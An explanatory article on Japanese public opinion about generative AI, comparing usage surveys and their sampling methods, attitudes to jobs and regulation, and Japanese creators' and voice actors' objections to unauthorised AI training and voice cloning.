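# Japanese public opinion on AI and the national debate over generative AI

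## How many people in Japan use generative AI, and why was uptake slow?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The two most used tools in Japan are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Google's Gemini. The Japanese government wants people to use such tools far more. *Japan's Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (Cabinet Office, 2026) restates the government's ambition for Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and describes a society in which almost all citizens, including those in small firms and rural regions, routinely use AI. Officials hope that AI will help with labour shortages, and to set an example they have rolled out a system called GENAI to 180,000 government employees.

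Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. According to the introduction to the communications ministry's 2026 white paper, the Act aims to promote AI research and use in a planned way to benefit daily life and the economy. It relies mainly on guidance rather than penalties. Under the Act, the cabinet adopted a first basic plan on 23 December 2025, with a warning that Japan was behind even some smaller economies in AI development and losing ground, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). In a draft of the plan, the government aimed for 50% of the public to use AI at first and 80% eventually, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025).

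Some surveys found that more than half of people in Japan were using generative AI by the middle of 2026, while another put the figure near 30%. Much of the difference comes from how researchers find their respondents. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from the population, for example by random telephone dialling, so people who are rarely online can still be included. For an online panel, they invite people who have already signed up to answer internet surveys. Panels are quick and cheap, but their members are probably more comfortable with digital tools than other people of the same age, so these surveys can overstate how many people use generative AI.

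### The communications ministry's series

Journalists and politicians most often quote figures from the annual white paper of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry asks whether people have used even one generative AI service in work or daily life, and it counts both current and past users, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The ministry's *Trends in Explosive AI Progress* (2025) gives a rate for Japan of 9.1% in the fiscal 2023 survey and 26.7% a year later. In the next white paper, the chapter *個人におけるAI利用* ("AI use by individuals", 2026) gives a rate of 58.8%.

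| Have used generative AI (%) | Japan | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 9.1 | 46.3 | 34.6 | 56.3 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 26.7 | 68.8 | 59.2 | 81.2 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 58.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 93.6 |
| Fiscal 2025, ages 20–69 only | 52.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 | 93.1 |

The last row covers only people aged 20 and over, as the two earlier surveys did. In fiscal 2025 the ministry added those aged 15 to 19, the heaviest users in Japan. The ministry gives the 52.2% for Japan in a footnote; the other three figures in that row are averages of its published age bands. Among people aged 20 and over, use in Japan rose from 26.7% to 52.2%, nearly doubling. This was the largest rise of the four countries, and the gap with the United States narrowed from 42 points to 22. The headline figures, which include the teenagers, imply a gap of 17 points.

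A survey company questioned an online panel of 1,236 people in Japan in January and February 2026, with 206 in each of six age bands, according to the ministry's note on method in *国内外における最新の情報通信技術の研究開発及びデジタル活用の動向に関する調査研究* (2026). The published 58.8% is exactly the plain average of the six bands, so teenagers, whose band covers only five years, count as much as everyone in their fifties. Halving the teenagers' weight to account for their shorter band lowers the figure to 55.8%. Japan also has many more people in their fifties than in their twenties, so weighting by population would lower it further.

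Even so, use is rising. Telecompaper's *Generative AI use in Japan nearly doubles as mobile habits shift* (2026) reports 51% use in a separate series run by the research institute of the mobile operator NTT Docomo, up from 27% in February 2025. The claim that Japanese people barely use generative AI was fair in fiscal 2023, when use was 9.1%, and arguable a year later, but it is now out of date.

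About three in ten Japanese users told the ministry that they use generative AI almost daily, compared with more than four in ten users in each of the other countries. Adjusting for the share of respondents who had ever used it, about 18% of all Japanese respondents used it almost daily and 38% at least weekly.

### Why one survey gives 56% and another 31%

Two surveys conducted in Japan in June 2026 produced estimates of generative AI use that look irreconcilable. The Nippon Research Center, which has surveyed people aged 20 to 69 four times a year since 2023, found that 56.3% had used generative AI and 50.4% were currently using it, according to Nippon.com Staff's *Generative AI Use on the Rise* (2026). The news agency Jiji approached 2,000 people aged 18 or older for interviews and got valid responses from 57.1% of them. Of these respondents, 30.8% said they use generative AI, according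 to Jiji Press's *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026).

Differences in wording and age range explain most of the gap of about 25 points between the Nippon Research Center and Jiji surveys. The Nippon Research Center asked the same people whether they had ever used generative AI and whether they currently used it, and the figure for current use was 5.9 points lower. Jiji asked only about current use. Jiji also had no upper age limit, whereas the Nippon Research Center surveyed people only up to age 69. The plain average of Jiji's five published age groups, all below 70, is 41.2%, about ten points above its overall rate, so people aged 70 and over must account for most of that difference. The remaining gap of some nine points, between 50.4% and 41.2%, is probably due to chance and to how each organisation found and questioned people. This estimate is rough because a plain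 average ignores the size of each age group.

The age breakdown gives a better view of what survey mode does.

| Age | Ministry, fiscal 2024, have used | Ministry, early 2026, have used | Nippon Research Center, June 2026, usage rate | Jiji, June 2026, use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | – | 91.7 | – | – |
| 20s | 44.7 | 78.2 | 68 | 53.3 (18–29) |
| 30s | 23.8 | 56.3 | 61 | 56.2 |
| 40s | 29.6 | 49.0 | 58 | 47.4 |
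| 50s | 19.9 | 44.2 | 55 | 27.4 |
| 60s | 15.5 | 33.5 | 45 | 21.9 |

The ministry's online panel and Jiji's interviews agree almost to the percentage point for people in their thirties and forties, despite their different wording. For people in their fifties and sixties, the panel's figures are 17 and 12 points higher. This is roughly what one would expect if people who join online panels are typical of 35-year-olds, nearly all of whom spend much of their time online, but unusual among 65-year-olds. However, the panel's figure is also 25 points higher for people in their twenties, which doesn't fit this explanation. Chance may be part of the reason, since Jiji had only about 1,140 valid responses across all ages.

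A third survey suggests that the way people are surveyed affects the result even more than the arithmetic above implies. *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査* ("Users surge to 55%, led by teenagers", 2026) reports that the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, screened 30,001 people over the internet in February 2026, again with no upper age limit, and concluded that 55% of people aged ten and over use generative AI. Even with over-70s included, the figure was far above Jiji's 31%, presumably because the over-70s who answer internet surveys are not typical of their age group.

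Whether Japan has met the government's 50% target depends on what counts as "use" and which population is measured. A majority of people aged 20 to 69 have probably tried generative AI, but it is doubtful that a majority of all adults use it.

### Pupils, employees and firms

Survey results differ most strikingly for teenagers. The Children and Families Agency surveyed 5,000 people aged 10 to 17 in November and December 2025, with valid answers from over 60%, and asked about generative AI for the first time. Jiji Press' *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (2026) reports that 46.2% of internet-using high-school pupils had used it, compared with 30.8% of junior-high pupils and 8.6% of elementary pupils aged ten or over. Weeks later, the communications ministry's online survey found a rate of 91.7% among those aged 15 to 19. The age ranges do not match exactly, and some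 of the ministry's respondents will have been university students, but these differences can hardly explain a rate twice as high. The ministry's figure is the weaker of the two because it rests on 206 teenagers who had signed up for online surveys. That figure also raised the headline national usage rate by more than six percentage points.

There is less evidence on employees, and most of it is commercial. In a survey of 1,003 regular employees by the research company PRIZMA, use rose in a year from 52% to 63% among those in their forties and from 48% to 56% among those in their fifties, according to 久遠's *生成AI利用の世代差、1年で24ptから10ptに縮小* ("Generation gap in generative AI use shrinks", 2026). Use at work is lower than use in general. Media Innovation's *生成AI導入企業44.0%へ倍増も個人利用が先行* ("Adopting firms double to 44.0%", 2026) puts it at 38.2% of company employees, though this source is an automatically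 written digest of six public surveys and should be treated with some care. Of 2,000 people who use AI in their jobs, 30% had started in 2025 or later, according to *AIの動作・分析・利用等の説明に関する意識調査* ("Attitudes to explanations of AI", 2026), a survey by the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body.

Estimates for firms vary even more than those for individuals. In *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* ("Progress of AI use in companies", 2026), the communications ministry reports that 86.4% of Japanese firms use generative AI in at least one task, up from 55.2% the year before, compared with 90.9% in the United States and 91.6% in Germany. But only 34.5% of the 10,312 businesses that responded to a March 2026 survey by Teikoku Databank, a credit research company, said they used it, as Kyodo News reported in *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers...* (2026).

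The ministry surveyed 515 managers from an online panel, not a sample of firms, and included only those at companies that had at least ten employees and had already begun to digitalise. More than two thirds of the managers worked for large companies. Teikoku Databank's survey includes many very small businesses, which are much less likely to use generative AI: 29.6% of firms with five or fewer employees used it, against 63.6% of those with over 1,000. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rate among even Teikoku Databank's largest firms is 23 points below the ministry's average. The ministry's question is also broadly worded, so a firm counts as a user if employees use a chatbot for their own minutes and emails. The ministry also left out managers who did not know their firm's policy on generative AI, some 7% of the sample. If all of them had worked at firms that didn't use it,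 the rate would have been about 80%.

Other surveys got different results because they questioned different kinds of businesses. クラウド Watch's *日本の生成AI活用、9割普及も効果は足踏み* ("Nine in ten adopt, but results stall", 2026) reports adoption of about 90%, from a survey by the consultancy PwC of managers at companies with sales of at least 50 billion yen. *生成ＡＩの活用に関するアンケート調査結果* ("Survey on the use of generative AI", 2026), from the state-owned Japan Finance Corporation (日本政策金融公庫), covers consumer-service businesses, which include restaurants and hairdressers, and reports that only 28.6% were even favourable to using generative AI. Teikoku Databank's figure of a third is the better guide to the ordinary Japanese business, which is small.

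### Explanations for the slow start

In the ministry's 2026 figures, the two main reasons people in Japan gave for never having used a text generator were that they saw no need for one in their life or work (42.4% of non-users) and that they did not know how to use one (38.8%). Lack of need was an even more common reason among non-users in the United States (47.7%) and Germany (50.9%), but far fewer there said they did not know how (18.5% and 16.5%). As a share of all respondents, about 17% in Japan had stayed away at least partly because they didn't know how to begin, compared with about 6% in each of the other two countries. Only 10.4% of Japanese non-users cited worries about leaks, security and safety, about half the American share.

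The "no need" answers are also hard to read as a sign of settled national indifference. A year earlier, the ministry had found almost the same share, 40.4%, giving this reason among people who had never used a text generator. But that group made up 76% of respondents then, compared with 45% in the later survey, so the share of all respondents who saw no need fell from about 31% to 19%. The two surveys sampled different people, and the second included teenagers, so they cannot show whether the same individuals went from refusing the technology to using it.

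Employers' caution is a stronger explanation for the slow uptake, though it more often meant having no clear policy than banning the technology. In 2024, when the ministry put firms' use at 46.8%, against 84.7% in the United States, Jiji Press' *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* ("47% of firms use generative AI, a gap with the West", 2024) described Japanese companies as starting carefully with minutes, emails and internal documents. In the ministry's latest company survey, 3.5% of Japanese managers reported a ban, fewer than in the United States (9.1%) or Germany (7.8%), and Teikoku Databank found bans at 0.4% of businesses. By contrast, 20.2% of Japanese firms lacked a clear policy, compared with 7.8% in the United States, and 27.0% had no organised effort to use the technology, compared with less than 5% in each of the other three countries.

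Japan's gap with the United States is widest in the middle of working life, which also suggests a lag in workplaces. Japanese respondents in their thirties and forties were about 31 percentage points behind Americans of the same age in ever having used generative AI, compared with 13 points for those in their twenties and 17 for those in their sixties. This evidence is only suggestive, because each American age band has just 104 people. Work was also the most common purpose among the users in Jiji's interviews, at 64.7%.

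Small firms have been slower to adopt generative AI. In the ministry's survey, 45.6% of small and medium-sized companies had no organised effort, compared with 18.1% of large ones. Lack of know-how was again the obstacle, named as a difficulty by 56.4% of the businesses that the Japan Finance Corporation surveyed, ahead of doubts about accuracy. Employees of such firms have nobody to show them what the tool is for, which may be why "no need" and "don't know how" so often appear together at the top of lists of reasons for not using it. According to Kyodo's account of the Teikoku Databank survey, smaller companies seemed to benefit more from the technology once they had adopted it, so their low adoption rate probably doesn't reflect a lack of uses.

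The remaining explanation is Japan's older population, and recent figures weaken it more than the others. The Nippon Research Center found that usage rates among people in their fifties and sixties rose from the low 20s in March 2025 to 55% and 45% respectively fifteen months later. The ministry's rates for the same two groups more than doubled in a year. Usage rose this much without the population getting younger, so age cannot have been a fixed barrier. Age also cannot explain why Japan trails in the ministry's international comparison, where every country has the same number of respondents in each age band.

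Part of the apparent surge among older people may reflect who joins online panels, since Jiji's interviewers found much lower use at these ages. It is also unclear whether the generations are converging. In the ministry's figures, younger people gained more points than older ones, and the gap between people in their twenties and sixties grew from 29 points to 45. 久遠 reports the reverse for employees, with the gap between those in their twenties and fifties shrinking from 24 points to 10. But its figures imply that use among employees in their twenties fell from 72% to 66%, which is more plausibly noise than a real decline. People over 70 still hold down the national total. Neither the ministry nor the Nippon Research Center surveys them, but Jiji's totals suggest that their use is very low.

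## What do people in Japan hope and fear from AI?

Most people in Japan have mixed feelings about AI, even though they use generative AI far more than they did in 2024. The best evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that interviewed a nationally representative sample of Japanese adults by telephone in spring 2025. Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. In Japan, 55% were equally concerned and excited, 28% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

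Across the 25 countries in the study, a median of 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited, so people in Japan were about as excited as people elsewhere and somewhat less worried. In the United States, 50% were mainly concerned. Germany's share (29%) was close to Japan's, and South Korea's was the lowest, at 16%.

Pew also found that 53% of Japanese adults had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of any country, though France and Germany were within two points. *Our Life With AI 2025* is an online survey of about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries, which the market research company Ipsos (2026) ran for Google that autumn. But only 4% of its Japanese respondents said they knew a lot about AI tools, the lowest share of the 21 countries, and another 21% said they knew nothing at all. The two results are compatible, because people can follow news about AI without using AI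 tools.

Older adults in Japan are much more worried about AI than younger ones. Pew found that 38% of those aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about it, compared with 16% of those aged 35 to 49, 14% of those under 35, and 28% of adults overall. The oldest group was also much less likely to have heard a lot about AI, at 39% compared with 77% of those under 35.

### Low expectations without much fear

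Other accounts are gloomier. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) calls Japanese opinion "strikingly pessimistic". It relies mainly on the 2024 Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual international survey in which people say whether they agree with statements about AI. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their own lives or society, unlike respondents in China and, on some points, South Korea.

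The 2025 edition had similar results. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), charts eight of the statements by country, and Japan has some of the lowest rates of agreement on all of them, including the statement that AI products make the respondent nervous. *AI in Asia* (Ipsos, 2026), a summary of the 2026 Monitor, also describes Japan as having lower levels of both excitement and nervousness. In Australia, 67% were nervous and 36% were excited, while in India 63% were nervous and 79% were excited.

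Someone who expects little from AI and isn't worried about it will agree neither that it is exciting nor that it makes them nervous. Readers will take this person for a pessimist if they look only at the excitement figures, or think the person is calm if they look only at the nervousness figures. Japanese respondents may also be less likely to agree with survey statements of any kind, in which case part of the pattern has nothing to do with AI.

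The answer options also affect the results. In the Google survey, Ipsos gave people four choices and no neutral one. In Japan, 55% chose one of the two options on the concerned side and 44% chose one of the two on the excited side. Nearly two thirds chose one of the two mixed options, such as being mostly concerned but somewhat excited. Pew's figure for concern was only 28%, but its survey had a large middle group. Splitting that group evenly between the two sides would give about 56% concerned and 44% excited, almost exactly what Ipsos found. The close match may be partly luck, as the samples and dates differ, but the two surveys clearly don't contradict each other.

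Japan's 44% looks unusually pessimistic mainly in comparison with other Asian countries. It is well below South Korea's 65% and the 21-country average of 53%, but close to France (43%), Britain (45%) and Germany (47%), and about ten points above the United States and Canada.

Ipsos also asked what impact AI was currently having in various areas of life. The table combines the "major" and "minor" answers and leaves out people who didn't know.

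| AI's current impact (% of respondents) | Japan: positive | Japan: none | Japan: negative | US: positive | US: none | US: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How we work | 46 | 32 | 11 | 46 | 8 | 25 |
| How we learn | 57 | 25 | 9 | 45 | 6 | 30 |
| Keeping information and systems secure | 44 | 29 | 16 | 28 | 12 | 32 |
| Identifying and treating diseases | 52 | 28 | 8 | 46 | 12 | 12 |
| How we make decisions | 41 | 31 | 15 | 36 | 10 | 33 |

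In both Japan and the United States, 46% of respondents saw a positive effect on work, but Americans were more than twice as likely as Japanese respondents to see a negative one. Almost a third of Japanese respondents saw no effect, compared with an average of 13% across the 21 countries. In all five areas, "no impact" was a more common answer in Japan than in any other country. The gaps described here are large, though small gaps in the table mean little because Ipsos recruited its American sample differently from the rest.

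Half of Japanese respondents said they were not that interested, or not interested at all, in learning about AI, compared with an average of 23%. Still, 57% were open to doing more with AI but wanted to be more confident about how to use it, the same as the average, while 34% said they would not be open to using it more even if they grew more confident. The 57% figure is consistent with the communications ministry's finding that many non-users don't use AI because they don't know how to start.

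People in Japan who use AI seem to get less practical help from it than users elsewhere. Ipsos's figures for particular uses evidently cover only people who had used AI, since more Japanese respondents reported using it for entertainment (58%) than had used it at all (46%). If so, 33% of Japanese users had used AI to save time on a task and 30% to improve their work, both about half the average. But 56% had asked it for advice about a personal or professional problem, the same as the average and twice the American share. People who mostly use a chatbot for conversation and advice have less reason to think that AI is changing how the country works.

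Japanese respondents also do not distrust the tools especially strongly. Ipsos found that 48% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to give accurate information, below the average of 62% but above the American 41%. For handling personal tasks, the figure was 43% in Japan and 25% in the United States. The hopes people express are modest. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article, citing an earlier ministry survey, reports that those open to using AI in future mainly wanted better search results, summaries and translations. It lists privacy, unreliable information, copyright and harm to young people's thinking among their common worries.

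### Jobs and the economy

Japanese opinion on AI and jobs varies greatly with the wording of the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Japan among six countries where more than 60% of respondents expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States and Canada, about two thirds expected the opposite. Yet the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article describes the Japanese as especially pessimistic about AI's effect on the job market and productivity.

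The two descriptions rest on different questions. In its summary of the Google survey, Ipsos (2026) describes a choice between two outcomes: AI at work will create new jobs and ultimately help workers, or it will eliminate jobs and ultimately hurt them. In Japan, 60% chose the first, while the 21-country average was an even split. In the AI Monitor, respondents could say that AI will make the job market better, make it worse or leave it the same, and the third option lowers the share answering "better". Because the 60% figure reflects a choice between only two options, it doesn't show that most people in Japan expect AI to create a large number of jobs.

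Workers whose companies already use AI may be more worried than the general public. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* reports that workers in Japanese companies that have adopted AI appear more concerned about losing jobs over the next ten years than similar workers abroad. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, suggests that many of these workers expect AI use to grow from a low base and that they may know less about its effects. So far, AI seems to have eliminated fewer jobs in Japan than elsewhere, possibly because of a labour shortage. The shortage would also explain why the public as a whole is fairly calm, since AI seems less threatening when employers can't fill vacancies.

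The OECD's finding covers only employees of firms that have adopted AI, so it doesn't conflict with the view of the wider public. Among workers, those who were younger or on non-standard contracts were more afraid of losing their jobs to AI, according to a 2017 analysis by the economist Masayuki Morikawa cited in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article. The analysis came years before ChatGPT, but it contrasts with Pew's finding that young people in Japan are the least worried about AI in daily life. They may still have the most to lose from it at work, because they have longer careers ahead of them.

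Employers in Japan seem to be doing little to prepare workers for AI. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online and asked employees how much their organisations supported the use of AI. According to Stanford HAI, respondents in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least support for AI literacy, which includes training. They also had less confidence that their employers governed AI responsibly.

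People can be excited about AI and still worry about jobs. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 74% of South Koreans were excited about AI, but only 14% thought it would improve the job market and 55% thought it would make the job market worse. If Japanese answers to the two-way question are a guide, people in Japan seem both less excited and less worried about jobs than South Koreans.

### Regulation, trust and weapons

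People in Japan are unsure whether their country can control AI. Pew asked how much they trusted various governments to regulate its use effectively.

| Trust to regulate AI, Japanese adults (%) | A lot or some | Not much or none | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 41 | 39 | 21 |
| European Union | 43 | 21 | 37 |
| United States | 41 | 32 | 27 |
| China | 7 | 73 | 20 |

Japanese adults' trust in their own country was 14 points below the 25-country median. They trusted the European Union and the United States about as much. The European Union's small lead means little, since more than a third were unsure about it. Trust in China, at 7%, was the lowest that Pew recorded in any of the 25 countries. As Poushter and colleagues note, people's general opinion of a foreign power strongly influences this answer, so the low figure probably reflects views of China more than views of Chinese AI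 law.

The 2025 AI Monitor found even less trust, with only 32% of Japanese respondents trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI. That was the second-lowest share of 30 countries, just above the United States (31%). Ipsos and Pew surveyed people at about the same time, so events can't explain the nine-point gap. Pew asked about "Japan" while Ipsos asked about the government, and people may trust their country more than its current government. Pew's interviews ended in April 2025, a month before parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, so neither figure reflects opinion of that law.

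People can have little trust in regulators and still want regulation. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Kyodo News reported that nearly 70% of people in Japan wanted rules on the development of AI chatbots. That poll is now mainly of historical interest, because very few people in Japan had used chatbots by then.

The more recent Google survey asked about regulation only as a way to protect affected industries. According to Stanford HAI, 33% of Japanese respondents gave priority to this, while 67% thought it more important to foster advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI. Respondents who wanted both faster medical research and strict rules on privacy, fake images or dangerous systems could not say so, so the 2023 and 2025 figures can't show that support for regulation has fallen. At least one rule had broad support. Across the 30 countries in the 2025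 AI Monitor, 79% of respondents wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, and Stanford HAI describes this view as shared in all of them.

These surveys provide much less evidence about views on extreme risks. Pew's published questions on AI covered awareness, feelings about AI in daily life and trust in regulators. A respondent who feared autonomous weapons, or AI systems that humans could no longer control, might still have been "equally concerned and excited" about AI in daily life. The 28% figure for people who were mainly concerned is therefore not an estimate of how many people in Japan fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

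Some academic evidence suggests that people's answers depend on which use of AI they have in mind. In an online questionnaire reported in *Octagon Measurement* (2022), Ikkatai and colleagues presented people in Japan with four scenarios of AI use, and respondents worried most about the one involving weapons. The survey took place before ChatGPT's public release, and answers about a weapons scenario don't show how likely people think a loss of human control is.

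### Why expectations are low

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article offers three explanations for Japanese pessimism: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in institutions, and low use of AI combined with worries about its risks. It appeared in March 2026, but its main public opinion data are from 2024, before most of the recent rise in use. Later evidence counts against all three, at least as explanations of fear.

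Economic pessimism may help to explain why few people in Japan expect AI to make them better off. Surveys find more of it there than in other Asian countries, and after decades of slow growth, people may doubt that any new technology will do much for them. But pessimism does not seem to be the main influence on Japanese views of AI. If people who expect hard times focus on what they could lose, and so see automation as a threat, most Japanese respondents should have expected AI to destroy jobs. Most chose the opposite answer. South Korea doesn't fit this explanation well either, because majorities there are excited about AI and also expect it to damage the job market.

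Distrust of institutions is a better-supported explanation. The argument is that people who distrust the government and large companies will also distrust a technology that both promote, as happened with Japan's national identity card, My Number. In Pew's survey, 52% of Japanese adults who were mainly excited about AI trusted Japan to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned. This link could run in either direction, since people who like AI may see less need for a strict regulator. Americans trust their government on AI about as little as the Japanese trust theirs, but are far more worried, so distrust alone doesn't determine how people feel. Distrust doesn't keep people from using AI either. In 2026, Ipsos found that majorities in every Asia-Pacific market it surveyed use AI tools even though they don't always trust them.

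The third explanation, that people are wary of AI because they haven't tried it, is the easiest to test. If it is right, attitudes should have improved as use among those aged 20 to 69 roughly doubled between the ministry's last two surveys. Japan still ranks low on excitement in the 2026 AI Monitor, so wider use has not raised Japanese enthusiasm to its neighbours' level. This test isn't decisive, because many of the new users had only just started. According to the article, the influence could also run both ways, with pessimists less likely to try AI in the first place.

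Age differences also cast doubt on the idea that familiarity reduces concern. In the ministry's fiscal 2024 survey, the closest in time to Pew's, people in their twenties were far more likely to have used generative AI than those in their thirties and forties. If that idea were right, people aged 35 to 49 should have been clearly more worried than the under-35s, but Pew found a difference of only two points. Concern was 22 points higher among those aged 50 and over, although people in their fifties were only moderately less likely to have used generative AI than people in their forties. Something else about being older must matter, perhaps a general unease with new technology or greater worry about fraud and false information.

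Low use is a more convincing explanation for low expectations. In the Google survey, people in Japan were the least likely of the 21 countries surveyed to have used an AI tool in the past year and the most likely to say that AI was having no impact on work. Those who had used AI rarely did so to save time. If employers provide the training that Japanese workers say they lack, more people may see AI as useful. They may also worry more about their jobs, as the OECD found among workers whose firms had already adopted AI.

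## Why do voice actors, animators and manga artists object to generative AI?

The Japanese public is only mildly worried about AI, but many people who draw, write or act for a living are angry about it. Few of them want a ban. They object to companies and anonymous users who train AI on their work or voices without permission or payment and publish competing imitations. Japanese copyright law permits much of that training. Voice actors have therefore turned to the right of publicity, which Japanese courts recognise and which lets well-known people control the use of their name and likeness to attract customers. In 2026 a court applied it to a voice for the first time.

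### What copyright law allows

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a copyrighted work without permission if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. Reading a manga for pleasure counts as enjoyment, but extracting statistical patterns from a million manga pages does not. The article lists data analysis, which includes AI training, as an example of a permitted use, and the exception also applies to companies that train for profit.

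The permission does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature of the work and the way it is used. The usual example is a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A developer who copies it without paying deprives the owner of a sale.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, published its interpretation of the law in March 2024 and a checklist for developers, users and rights holders that July, according to the Cabinet Office's *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況* ("Progress on the 2025 intellectual property programme", 2026). The interpretation, which doesn't bind the courts, treats training and output as separate acts, so an output can be unlawful even if the training was lawful.

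A developer might adapt an image generator using only one manga artist's pages. If the aim is to pick up general features such as line work and colouring, Article 30-4 probably covers the copying, because copyright protects particular expression and not style. If the developer wants the model to reproduce the artist's actual drawings, the copying is also meant to let people enjoy the work. Article 30-4 doesn't cover that purpose, so the developer needs permission.

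A user then asks the model for the artist's best-known character and posts the picture online. A court would ask whether the picture shares the original's creative expression and whether it derives from the original. The agency considers that a work's presence in the training data will normally establish that the picture derives from it, even if the user had never seen the manga. The post would therefore probably infringe copyright, whether or not the training was lawful. Many illustrators most fear a different case, in which the user asks for a new character in the same style. The artist will then usually have no claim, even if thousands of such pictures drive down the price of the artist's own work.

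### What creators object to

Surveys of creators have found far more alarm than surveys of the public. In 2023 the association Arts Workers Japan received almost 27,000 responses to an online questionnaire, and about 94% of respondents were worried about harm from AI such as copyright infringement. The Freelance League of Japan received 24,991 responses to an online survey in 2025, many of them from illustrators and manga artists. Nearly 89% saw AI as a threat to their livelihood, while about 12% said their income had already fallen. Respondents to both surveys chose to take part, so people who were already worried were probably more likely to answer. The results therefore show that a very large number of creators are worried, but not what share of the profession is. Far more respondents in 2025 saw a threat to their livelihood than reported lost income, which suggests that most were worried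 about future losses.

Voice actors, known in Japan as seiyu, have organised the most visible campaign. In October 2024, 26 of them launched "No More Unauthorised Generative AI" with video appeals. Soon afterwards, their union and two management associations asked producers to keep AI voices out of anime and dubbed films, get actors' consent for other uses and label synthetic voices.

Voice actors explained their objections at a Justice Ministry hearing on 28 May 2026. Yuko Kaida, speaking for a group of them, said they did not reject generative AI itself, according to the minutes (Ministry of Justice, 2026). Megumi Ogata said her colleagues held different views of AI but all opposed its unauthorised use. The actors described AI versions of their voices singing, reading texts aloud and speaking sexual lines. Jun Fukuyama said that, as a human being, he found it frightening for strangers to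 publish words he had never spoken.

Yuko Sasaki, a voice actor and executive of the Japan Actors Union, described removal requests the union made to two voice services. In July 2025 the American voice-generation site Fish Audio took down 128 items fairly quickly at the union's request, but suspicious new ones have kept appearing. That September the union turned to Nijivoice, a service from a subsidiary of the Japanese internet group DMM. The union used a commercial app to pick out likely matches among 129 voices, then asked the actors. Of the 53 voices in its removal request, actors identified 18 as their own and called 35 very similar. All but one of the actors said the company had never contacted them, and the remaining actor had refused consent. Nijivoice closed in February 2026, still denying that it had infringed anyone's rights.

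In the union's check, actors recognised their own voices, but this does not prove that the company trained on their recordings. The union had told the actors which voices to listen for, and Sasaki mentioned no blind test with other listeners. The actors later told the panel that ordinary listeners are, if anything, quicker to hear a resemblance, because actors notice differences in the acting.

There are too many imitations for individual complaints to have much effect. In about two months of 2025, a rights-protection body found more than 43,000 images and videos suspected of using Japanese celebrities' and voice actors' likenesses or voices without consent, according to Japan Today's *43,000 non-consensual AI celebrity deepfakes created in 2 months*. Ogata told the hearing that her small agency lacked the time and means to pursue every case. Actors also hesitate to sue over a character's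 voice, because the companies that jointly fund an anime have a say in the character and choose the cast of the next show.

New actors have the least protection. For roughly their first five years they earn 16,000 yen per episode, however many lines they speak, and most also have part-time jobs. Sasaki said that many Nijivoice voices came from adult recordings by actors who would be too embarrassed to complain in public. If AI takes over minor roles and routine narration, it will remove the jobs in which beginners learn the craft. This fear is reasonable, but there is little data behind it so far, and nobody at the hearing put a figure on such losses.

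Manga and anime companies came into conflict with OpenAI after it released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and users quickly made clips with well-known anime characters. OpenAI had at first expected rights holders to opt out if they objected, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised them more control. In late October the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy trade body whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked OpenAI to stop using members' works for training without permission. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and that letting rights holders object later doesn't remove liability. Days later, major manga publishers, including Kodansha, Shueisha and Kadokawa, issued a joint statement asking for prior consent, payment and openness about training data.

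CODA's objection to the clips was strong, because recognisable characters are protected expression. Its objection to training was weaker, because Article 30-4 often permits training without consent. CODA's best argument was that Sora 2 reproduced particular works so closely that OpenAI could not have copied them for analysis alone. That argument also depends on what OpenAI copied and where, because Japanese copyright law, including its exceptions, may not apply to training abroad.

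### Studios, licensed voices and the case for open training

Some studios see AI as a way to cope with a shortage of staff. Netflix gave this reason in January 2023 for using AI-generated backgrounds in *The Dog & the Boy*, a three-minute anime. Many artists replied that the industry's poor pay had caused the shortage. *Twins Hinahima*, a 2025 television special, used AI assistance in more than 95% of its shots, and human artists reworked the results. These two productions don't show whether AI relieves overworked animators or replaces them. A studio could use the time it saves to improve schedules, or it could hire fewer beginners to draw the frames between key poses.

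Voice actors who license their own voices make a stronger case for coexistence with AI, because they decide how those voices are used. Yuki Kaji, a star of *Attack on Titan*, has run his own voice-AI project for about three years while campaigning against unauthorised copies. He told the hearing that disgust at such copies was a main reason artists distrusted AI in general. Aoni Production, a large agency, agreed in 2024 to let the company CoeFont offer AI versions of ten actors' voices for uses such as navigation and announcements, but not for acting.

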